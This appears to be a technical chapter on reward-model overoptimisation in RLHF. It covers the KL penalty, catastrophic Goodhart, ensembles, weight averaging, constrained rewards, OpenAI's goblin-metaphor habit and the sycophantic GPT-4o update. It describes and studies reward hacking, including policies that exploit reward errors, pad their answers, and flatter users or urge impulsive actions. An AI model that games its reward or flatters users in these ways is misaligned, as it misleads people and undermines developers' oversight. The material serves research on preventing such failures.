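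To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward under best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and was slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the square root did better in the tests.

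In either version, data has sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, and doubling the data justifies at most about 0.7 nats of extra KL. The rule determines how the KL limit should grow but not its starting value, which depends on how well comparisons for one prompt carry over to others. Aouad and colleagues also did no reinforcement learning and used no human labels, but they tested a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates training with a KL penalty, and it followed the same rule.

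### What has to be true for optimisation to be safe

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. If both are normally distributed and the error is independent of the true reward, optimisation is inefficient but harmless. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then rises with the proxy reward at a fixed rate:

true reward's variance / (true reward's variance + error's variance)

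If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. Choosing an answer with a higher score still helps. The gold reward in their experiments eventually fell, so their reward models' errors must break at least one of these assumptions.

Aouad and colleagues' proof shows that another kind of reward model would be safe. If each score equalled the average true reward given the comparison data, the proxy and true rewards would agree on average for any policy trained on that data. Answers unlike any that raters had seen would get an average score, because the data would provide no reason to expect better. Real reward models extrapolate and sometimes give unfamiliar answers extremely high scores.

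How well the KL penalty works depends heavily on how extreme those scores are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. Such a policy almost always gives ordinary answers but very occasionally gives one with an enormous score.

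The table compares a heavy-tailed example, where the chance that an answer from the reference model scores above t is 1/t³, with a light-tailed one, where that chance is exp(−t). In every row, the average reward rises by at least about 10.

| Chance of a score above t | t | Chance under the new policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ | 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1/t³ | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
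| exp(−t) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| exp(−t) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the KL penalty for this trick shrinks to almost nothing as the scores become more extreme. If the enormous scores are errors, the true reward hardly changes, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. With light tails, the penalty stays at about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL coefficient approaches zero. Neither theorem establishes what a real training run will find. The first shows only that bad policies with a low KL penalty exist.

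To test the assumption about tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random text, but the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could exploit with a small KL divergence. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.03. Zhang and colleagues found high-scoring gibberish for a newer reward model, but it was also too improbable to exploit under an ordinary KL penalty. The evidence therefore suggests light tails, although no search can cover every possible text, and light-tailed rewards do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

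The independence assumption looks much weaker. Kwa and colleagues say it seems to be violated in practice, and they suggest this is the most likely explanation for the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues also give an example of how dependence does harm. True rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exactly right except on middling answers, whose true reward is between −1 and 1. Its errors on those answers average zero, with a standard deviation of 2, so it is unbiased at every level of quality. But nearly all the highest scores belong to middling answers with large positive errors, so however strictly we select for high scores, the average true reward can't rise much above 1.

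### A guarantee that allows dependent errors

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r on the reference policy's behaviour, but allow any kind of error elsewhere. Developers can at least estimate r. The paper defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leaves the true reward below that of the reference policy.

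Their guarantee replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, written χ². To compute it, one divides each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, subtracts 1, squares the result and averages over the reference model's answers. With both rewards measured in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The idea is to split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward, with weight r, and an unrelated part, with weight √(1 − r²). The unrelated part can add at most its weight times √χ² to the proxy's gain, so any gain beyond that must come from the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the matching penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a less accurate proxy needs a stronger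 penalty.

If a reward model ranks 75% of the reference model's answer pairs correctly and both rewards are normally distributed, r is about 0.71. The formula then guarantees a gain of 0.22 standard deviations for best-of-2 sampling, 0.32 for best-of-4 and 0.21 for best-of-8. It doesn't guarantee any gain for best-of-16. The guarantee is very cautious because it has to cover the worst errors compatible with the correlation. With independent errors, best-of-16 would gain about 1.25 standard deviations.

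The chi-squared penalty also stops the policy from exploiting rare, enormous scores. In the first row of the table, the KL divergence is 0.15 but χ² is about 100,000, because χ² squares the probability ratio and so penalises large increases in probability very heavily.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in how often the policy reaches each situation, as well as changes in its choices once there, because a small change in one action can lead to a very different situation. They tested this on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. It gave a higher true reward in all the environments than penalising changes in actions alone, and chi-squared was usually less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. The method requires an extra network to estimate the divergence. Developers also have to estimate r from human judgements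 of the reference model's own answers, because a correlation from another benchmark doesn't satisfy the assumption.

### Missing features and small errors

A reward can also fail because it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider an agent with limited resources and a proxy reward that includes only some of the things its user cares about. They identify the conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy indefinitely drives the user's overall benefit arbitrarily low.

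Suppose, for example, that a reply has 10 units of space to divide between clear advice, a, and necessary caveats, c. The true reward is ln a + ln c, but the proxy is only ln a.

| Advice | Caveats | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Optimisation helps at first by adding advice the reply lacked, then does harm by removing caveats to make room for more. This harm would not occur if the reply could grow indefinitely. Real reward models seldom ignore a feature completely, but some come close, such as the one in the previous section that usually gave higher scores to answers without a necessary caveat. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting the user update the proxy over time can improve results.

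A developer could avoid these problems with a proxy that nobody can hack, but Skalse and colleagues found in 2022, as Laidlaw and colleagues report, that such a proxy has to be equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can be hacked. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% has a true reward of 1.2 and a proxy reward of 0.8. Switching to B every time raises the proxy reward to 1 but lowers the true reward to 1. The standard is demanding, since fully optimising this proxy would still select C, the best answer. The result rules out a guarantee for every possible change of policy, but a particular training run may still improve the model.

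In tasks with many steps, even a small error in the reward can ruin the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the real goal is worth M, but the proxy also gives M/20 for an intermediate state that is useful only for reaching that goal. If M is 100 and the agent can reach the goal only once in 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The best policy for the proxy therefore never reaches the goal. Similarly, the boat in CoastRunners kept hitting targets instead of finishing the race.

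### Setting the KL coefficient

None of these theorems supplies a KL coefficient for a particular model, but a rough calculation gives a starting point. If the reward model's scores for the reference model's answers are roughly normal with standard deviation s, then the optimal policy satisfies

KL = s² / (2 × KL coefficient²)

With s = 1, a coefficient of 0.5 leads to a distance of 2 nats, 0.25 to 8 nats and 0.1 to 50 nats. Halving the coefficient quadruples the distance, so it makes sense to try values on a logarithmic scale. Doubling all the reward model's scores has the same effect as halving the coefficient, so a developer who switches to a new reward model and keeps the old coefficient may be optimising much harder without realising it. These distances assume full optimisation, and real runs often stop well short of that.

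Some developers choose a target KL instead, and adjust the coefficient during training to stay near it. This makes runs easier to compare, but Kwa and colleagues expect this method to fail if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. The policy could then raise its average reward at the same KL by making rare hacks more extreme, while its ordinary answers get worse.

Lambert calls the KL penalty the main control on optimisation in practice. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence, though it raised the proxy reward. It only made training settle at a lower KL divergence, and stopping a run without the penalty at that point would have produced as good a gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty also helps to preserve variety in the answers, which a later section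 covers.

### Stopping early

To stop early, a developer saves copies of the policy during training and later picks one. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so copies saved at equal intervals are about equally spaced in d, the square root of KL. This spacing suits the fitted curves, which change smoothly with d.

The proxy reward usually keeps rising during training, so it can't be used to pick the best copy of the model. People can instead compare each copy's answers with the reference model's on prompts not used in training. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so copies that win 62% and 64% of the time are practically tied. The earlier one is usually the better choice, because quality changes little near its peak and training too long does more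 harm than stopping too early.

Which version of a model is best depends on the measure. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, released a version that scored higher in maths, coding and reasoning rather than versions that did better on chat benchmarks judged by other models.

### Capping or reshaping the reward

A cap lowers every score above a limit to that limit. A capped reward cannot have a heavy upper tail, so capping prevents catastrophic Goodhart. It also reduces the damage from less extreme errors. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish outscores a typical GPT-5 answer by enough that, with a KL coefficient of 0.05, the difference could offset 526 nats of improbability. A cap at 20 points would reduce that to 50 nats.

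The reward cap has to apply to each answer separately. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting the average reward, such as by passing it through a logistic function, makes things worse when errors are heavy-tailed. Once the average is near its ceiling, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing its KL divergence, so it returns to ordinary answers with a few extreme hacks.

Capping a reward can itself make the reward wrong, as Kwa and colleagues warn with the example of a trading agent rewarded for its profit. If the developer caps the reward, the agent has no incentive to pursue a huge gain over a large one, or to keep a loss from becoming ruinous if there is also a lower limit. However, clipping each change in score to between −1 and 1 is standard in the Atari games that researchers use to test reinforcement learning.

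For a language model, a sensible place to cap the reward is the score above which raters no longer prefer the higher-scoring answer. A smooth curve that flattens near that score would keep a little of the ranking among good answers. Neither the cap nor the curve helps with errors at lower scores. For example, if omitting a vital caveat raises an answer's score from 12 to 18, a cap of 20 leaves the whole increase in place.

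### Finding the peak without a gold reward

Outside experiments, developers have no gold reward to plot. Lambert describes how Anthropic's researchers dealt with this by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They ran reinforcement learning against the first model and scored the policy with both. If the first model's score keeps rising and the second's does not, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first model.

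Splitting the data does surprisingly little harm if Aouad and colleagues' rule holds, since halving 300,000 comparisons lowers √(log M) by only 3%. But the two models learn from the same raters, so they share the raters' biases. If both reward length, both scores will rise as the answers get longer. Lambert similarly distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, because a policy can earn higher scores from a reward model, even on new prompts, while users become less satisfied. The split therefore detects some overoptimisation, but agreement between the two models doesn't prove that training is still helping. Combining several reward models during training can also delay the peak, as the next section explains.

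A developer can use best-of-n sampling, which needs no training of the policy, to estimate in advance where further optimisation starts to harm. Suppose raters judge the best of 6 and the best of 147 answers, which correspond to d = 1 and d = 2, and the gains over a random answer are 0.8 and 1.2 on some common scale. Solving the best-of-n formula gives α = 1 and β = 0.2, so the peak should be at d = 2.5. A second gain of 1.1 instead moves the peak to d = 2.1, which lowers the estimate from 6.25 nats to 4.4. Two measurements are clearly too few, and a developer would want several values of n and many prompts.

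The KL divergence at this peak is the wrong limit for reinforcement learning, which needs much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. The proxy reward at the peak is a better guide, because the two methods look more alike when compared by proxy reward. When the policy's average proxy reward approaches that level, the developer can pause training and ask people to compare the policy's newest answers with those from an earlier version.

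## Combining several rewards

Stopping early limits how far a policy can exploit a reward's errors. Developers can also add other rewards, hoping that their errors cancel out. This is most needed when a reward has one narrow purpose, because the policy can learn unintended behaviours from it.

### A reward for a "Nerdy" personality

OpenAI trained its models for ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality with a separate reward that favoured playful replies. That reward also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins, as OpenAI explained in *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

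The company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in their investigation. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common, which did not look especially alarming. Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found most of them in Nerdy replies. These replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

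The personality's written instructions were to use playful language, which explained part of the difference. To see whether training also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained a creature word with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

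The reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so rewarding a style in one setting can make it more likely in another. Developers also fine-tune models on answers that models wrote earlier, which can carry a habit into later training. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

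OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It used the words more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with that personality, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress them.

The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. OpenAI reported how often the reward favoured creature words, but not by how much, and reported no comparison run without the reward. Even a small preference could have been enough. At β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.1 points multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(0.1/0.05), or 7.4. If a second reward had included no bonus for goblins, averaging the two rewards would have halved the bonus and cut that factor to 2.7.

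### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores into one reward:

mean = sum of the scores / number of models

minimum = lowest score

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it is large when the models disagree. The constant λ sets how much disagreement counts against an answer. The table applies the rules to four answers, with λ = 0.5.

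| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamed, one model wrong | 3, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Gamed, all models wrong | 3, 2.8, 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.90 |
| Excellent, one model too harsh | 3, 2.5, 0.9 | 2.13 | 0.9 | 1.73 |

One model wrongly gives the gamed answer a 3, which outweighs the two low scores, so the mean ranks the gamed answer above the honest one. The minimum ranks the gamed answer below the honest one, and would do so as long as any one model scored it correctly. However, the minimum also ranks the excellent answer below the merely honest one. The penalised mean ranks both pairs correctly only when λ is between about 0.12 and 1.4. Below that range, the gamed answer scores higher than the honest one, and above it, the honest answer scores higher than the excellent one.

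If all three models make the same mistake, every rule picks the gamed answer. The variance penalty is then close to zero because their scores are similar.

The minimum also depends on each model's zero point, which comparisons leave arbitrary for every prompt, as the first section explained. Suppose the first model's scores for this prompt were all 10 points lower. The honest answer would score −9, 1 and 1, and the gamed one −7, 0.2 and 0.4, so the gamed answer would now have both the higher minimum and the higher penalised mean. The difference between the plain means would stay at 0.2. To address this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small term to the reward model's loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

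### What experiments with ensembles found

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, differing only in data order and the random starting values of the final layer. Because human raters often disagree, the team ran the experiment both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped.

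With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of small reward models (44 million parameters each) improved the final gold reward over a typical single model by about 30%, or about 75% when the labels were noisy. Ensembles that used the minimum or the penalised mean of their models' rewards showed no overoptimisation, with or without noisy labels, but those that used the plain mean did overoptimise when the labels were noisy.

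In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum score or its mean with a variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, and it barely reduced the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the policy's improvement. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the plain mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Four reward models did noticeably better than three, while a fifth added little.

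These results may overstate how well ensembles work, because flipping labels at random does not create a shared bias. Real raters make many of the same mistakes, such as preferring long answers.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human preference data and came to a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times, which produced 25 reward models at each size. This let them compare ensembles built on one pretrained model with ensembles built on five.

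On ordinary held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining had the same top-scoring answer more often, and they also scored one another's top answers too highly.

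The table shows how often the best-of-n summaries beat those of the original policy, using the largest reward models and the mean score.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Pretraining probably matters because it determines which features of a text a model can represent. If a pretrained model represents confidence and correctness in nearly the same way, every reward model built on it is likely to confuse the two. Eisenstein and colleagues make a similar point about Anthropic's check from the previous section, which used one reward model to train the policy and another to monitor it. Both reward models shared the same pretraining, so the gap between their scores may have understated the reward hacking.

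These win rates came from a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so the team repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated the policies from ensembles higher, but its judgements showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. The choice of rule for combining rewards made little difference in these experiments, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

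The reward models in an ensemble shared some errors even when they were pretrained differently. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning the share rose to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, because making fewer claims reduces the chance of an error. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores for these changes, so disagreement between the models did not reveal the errors.

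A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors limit an ensemble. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, then for k models

error variance of the mean = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

When the reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.2, averaging five models removes 64% of the error variance. With ρ = 0.8, it removes 16%, and adding more models can never remove more than 20%. Pretraining each model separately is expensive, but adding models that make the same mistakes also costs money and does little to reduce the error.

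### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times the computing of running one. To reduce this, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a single network with three separate output layers, which achieved about the same gold reward as three complete models. But the three outputs share nearly all of the network, so they would probably all overrate the list-writing habit too. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles whose models differed in more than the output layer resisted reward hacking better.

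The *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses a single reward model instead of an ensemble. The model predicts a range for each score, and training subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. This works only if the model is uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore evaluates such models on both their accuracy and how well their uncertainty matches their errors.

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) average the weights of several reward models to make a single one, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary reward model. They fine-tune the models from one pretrained model, varying the training settings, the order of the data and, in some cases, the starting checkpoint. The models must share their pretraining because otherwise their weights are incompatible and averaging them does not work.

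Averaging the weights of several reward models can suppress chance features more than averaging their scores does. Suppose a chance feature affects the score through two weights multiplied together, and both weights are 1 in one reward model and 0 in another. Averaging the scores keeps half of the feature's effect, while averaging the weights keeps only a quarter (0.5 × 0.5). If both weights are 1 in both models, the feature keeps its full effect either way. Ramé and colleagues argue that this is why their weight-averaging method handles noisy labels better than an ordinary ensemble, since each model memorises different wrong labels.

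In summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to the researchers' automatic judge. Averaging more models improved the policy and delayed its collapse, but its quality still fell eventually.

WARM's models must share the same pretraining, although Eisenstein and colleagues found different pretraining most useful. WARM also cannot penalise disagreement between models, because it produces a single score, and it cannot remove a bias that all the models learned. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that WARM and two other supposedly robust reward models all scored biased answers above unbiased ones.

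### How much disagreement should count

The three rules for ensembles look like separate inventions, but *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives them from one formula. It imagines an adversary who can shift probability towards the lower scores in an ensemble, but pays a KL penalty for doing so. If β is the weight on that penalty, the worst the adversary can do is

effective reward = −β × log(average of exp(−score / β))

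The result is close to the mean when β is very large, because the adversary can then change almost nothing, and it falls to the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus variance/(2β). The paper notes that this β could differ from the one in the ordinary KL penalty on the policy, but it uses the same value for both, so developers don't need to tune the variance weight λ, which equals 1/(2β).

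The table applies both versions to the gamed answer with scores of 3, 0.2 and 0.4. The honest answer's effective reward is always 1.

| β | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | −6.93 |

The gamed answer wins only at β = 10, where the policy barely moves from the reference model anyway. Harder optimisation needs more caution, which the formula provides automatically.

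At β = 0.1, the shorter formula gives a reward far below the lowest of the three scores. The paper still recommends it as the default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution can't be estimated from a few models. With five models, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. A simple safeguard would be to use the minimum score whenever the formula gives a lower result.

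Uncertainty alone does not justify a penalty. The same paper shows that extending the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues to uncertain rewards reverses the sign, so the effective reward is the mean *plus* variance/(2β). The argument for a penalty is that training selects for high scores, which are more often overestimates than underestimates. This applies to uncertainty about what raters would say. If raters want different things, penalising their disagreement would favour bland answers.

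### Rewards for different qualities

The models in an ensemble all estimate the same thing, but developers also combine rewards for different qualities, such as helpfulness, safety and correct format, often by adding them with fixed weights. In a weighted sum, a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another, which is reasonable for tone and brevity but dangerous for safety.

With a constraint, developers instead maximise one reward while keeping another measure within a limit. Suppose a cost model scores how harmful each answer is. Training then uses

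reward = helpfulness − multiplier × cost

and after each step it updates the multiplier:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier, which never goes below zero, rises while the answers are too harmful and falls once they are within the limit, as it did in the experiments in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025). Somebody still has to choose the limit. In the same experiments, looser limits made the model more helpful but also more harmful.

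Suppose a prompt has a risky answer with helpfulness 5 and cost 3, and a careful one with helpfulness 3 and cost 1. With a fixed multiplier of 0.5, the risky answer wins by 3.5 to 2.5. If average cost is instead limited to 1.5, and we ignore the KL penalty, the multiplier rises until the two answers score equally. The best policy then gives the risky answer 25% of the time, because 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. An average limit permits some bad answers as long as enough others are harmless. To exclude the risky answer, developers would have to lower the limit to 1 or apply it to each answer separately.

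Each component of a combined reward is a useful guide only up to some threshold score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) controlled overoptimisation by constraining each component to its useful range, with the constraints' multipliers acting as changing weights. They also found that correlations between the components substantially shift these thresholds. If two rewards both rise with length, for example, training to raise one also raises the other, so thresholds found by training on each reward alone may be wrong for the pair.

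Finding the thresholds requires a trusted measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version for a single reward model, in which developers train several policies without a KL penalty, compare the proxy reward with a gold reward, and choose the most cautious stopping point. Moskovitz and colleagues also propose a method that searches for the thresholds within a single training run. This uses less compute but still needs an evaluation to guide the search.

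Developers can also wait until after training to decide how to weight the rewards. *Rewarded soups* (2023) trains a separate policy on each reward, then averages the policies' parameters in whatever proportion the developer wants. This sometimes works better than training on a weighted sum of the rewards, possibly because averaging also makes a model more stable.

### When the stated weights mislead

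Training does not always apply the weights that a developer chooses. GDPO, a relative of GRPO, standardises each reward within a group of answers before adding the rewards up. Suppose four answers are all correct and have length scores of 0.61, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.76. The correctness reward is the same for all four, so it has no effect. Standardising turns the length scores into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, a range of 2.68. If two of the answers had been wrong, the standardised correctness rewards for right and wrong answers would have differed by only 2. A trivial difference in length can therefore affect training as much as correctness does on other prompts.

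*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this as one possible reason why GDPO did worse than the paper's own method, which accounts for correlations between rewards. That method also departed from the intended weights, even giving length or structure a negative weight. It still had a higher total under the intended weights, mostly because more of its answers had a readable format and scored above zero.

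Giving a quality more weight in the reward can make it worse. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of business procedures. When correct syntax received 60% of the weight, a Llama model scored 0.662 on syntax, compared with 0.926 under another version of the reward. The model had settled on a narrow kind of output that mostly broke the syntax rules. A Qwen model responded better to the weights, so weights that work for one model may fail for another.

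Some methods adjust the weights during training. *JudgePanel* (2026) gives each component a target score. A component's weight rises quickly while its average score is below the target and falls slowly once it is above. This shifts training away from easy requirements, such as format, that the policy has already learned. However, a component may stay below its target because its grader is unreliable, and the method would put more weight on the worst signal. *JudgePanel* reduces this risk by keeping each weight between fixed limits.

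### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. The company normally tests many small changes separately and then combines them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

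One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how harmless changes can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.6 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each favour the flattering answer by 0.35. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 is as follows.

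| Rewards in use | Candid answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| Primary and one new signal | 0.25 | 7.6% |
| Primary and both new signals | −0.10 | 73% |

A developer who tested each new signal alone would see only a modest rise in flattery. When the signals are combined, the primary reward no longer determines the outcome, even though neither it nor its weight has changed.

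The review before launch also failed. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No evaluation specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

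The A/B tests were a poor check because they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained to please users was likely to do well on all of them. The testers' impressions were vague but came from a different source and did not share that bias.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

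In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might help, but people can be satisfied for a long time with a model that flatters them. In its second account, OpenAI went further and committed to testing for sycophancy before launches, giving more weight to experts' impressions, and blocking a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B test results are good.

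OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and did not publish the weights or the results of removing each change in turn. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the thumbs data contributed compared with the other changes.

### Testing rewards together

Before training on several rewards, developers can measure whether the rewards' errors differ. They can sample answers from the policy, pick those that each reward scores highest, and ask people to rate them on the same scale. Subtracting the human ratings from each reward's scores gives its errors, and the correlation between two rewards' errors shows how much the second adds. Held-out comparisons are less useful for this because Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models looked almost identical on them.

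If the correlation is high, another reward model of the same kind will not help much, but a different kind of reward may. For instance, a program that checks whether cited sources exist is unaffected by how confident an answer sounds, so it can catch invented references that an ensemble of reward models might miss. The human ratings need a separate check for biases that the raters share with the rewards.

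Developers can test the weights with best-of-n sampling before any reinforcement learning. They draw 64 answers to each prompt, score them once with every reward, and see which answers win under different weights, without having to draw new answers for each set of weights. With three optional signals, comparing all eight combinations, including the one with none of them, can reveal problems that appear only when two signals are used together. People can then judge the winning answers, while a program measures changes in length, lists, agreement with the user and unusual words.

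Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n sampling, can spread a habit to prompts where the reward never applied, as happened with the goblins. So a combination that passes the best-of-n test still needs a short training run, with checks on prompts outside the reward's intended use.

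## Updating the reward during training

A reward that passes every test before training can still fail later, because the policy's answers change while the reward stays the same. Developers can reduce this problem by updating the reward as training goes on.

### Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

A reward model learns from answers that an earlier policy wrote. As the policy improves, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from, a mismatch called distribution shift. Optimisation makes this mismatch especially harmful because it pushes the policy towards whichever of these new answers the reward model overrates.

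Suppose raters compared answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer answer in each pair was better. The reward model learned to give 1 point for every 100 words. The true reward rises at the same rate up to 200 words, then falls by 0.2 points for each further 100 words of padding.

| Length in words | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 |
| 400 | 4 | 1.6 |
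| 800 | 8 | 0.8 |

The reward model ranks every pair in its original range correctly, so a test on held-out comparisons from that range would not reveal the error. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, it gives the 800-word answer a 99.8% chance of beating the 200-word one, when the true figure is 23%. At β = 0.25, the 6-point lead multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(6/0.25), or about 26 billion, so the policy would learn to write at that length even if the reference model almost never did. Correcting the error requires people to compare long answers, since more comparisons of short ones would not help.

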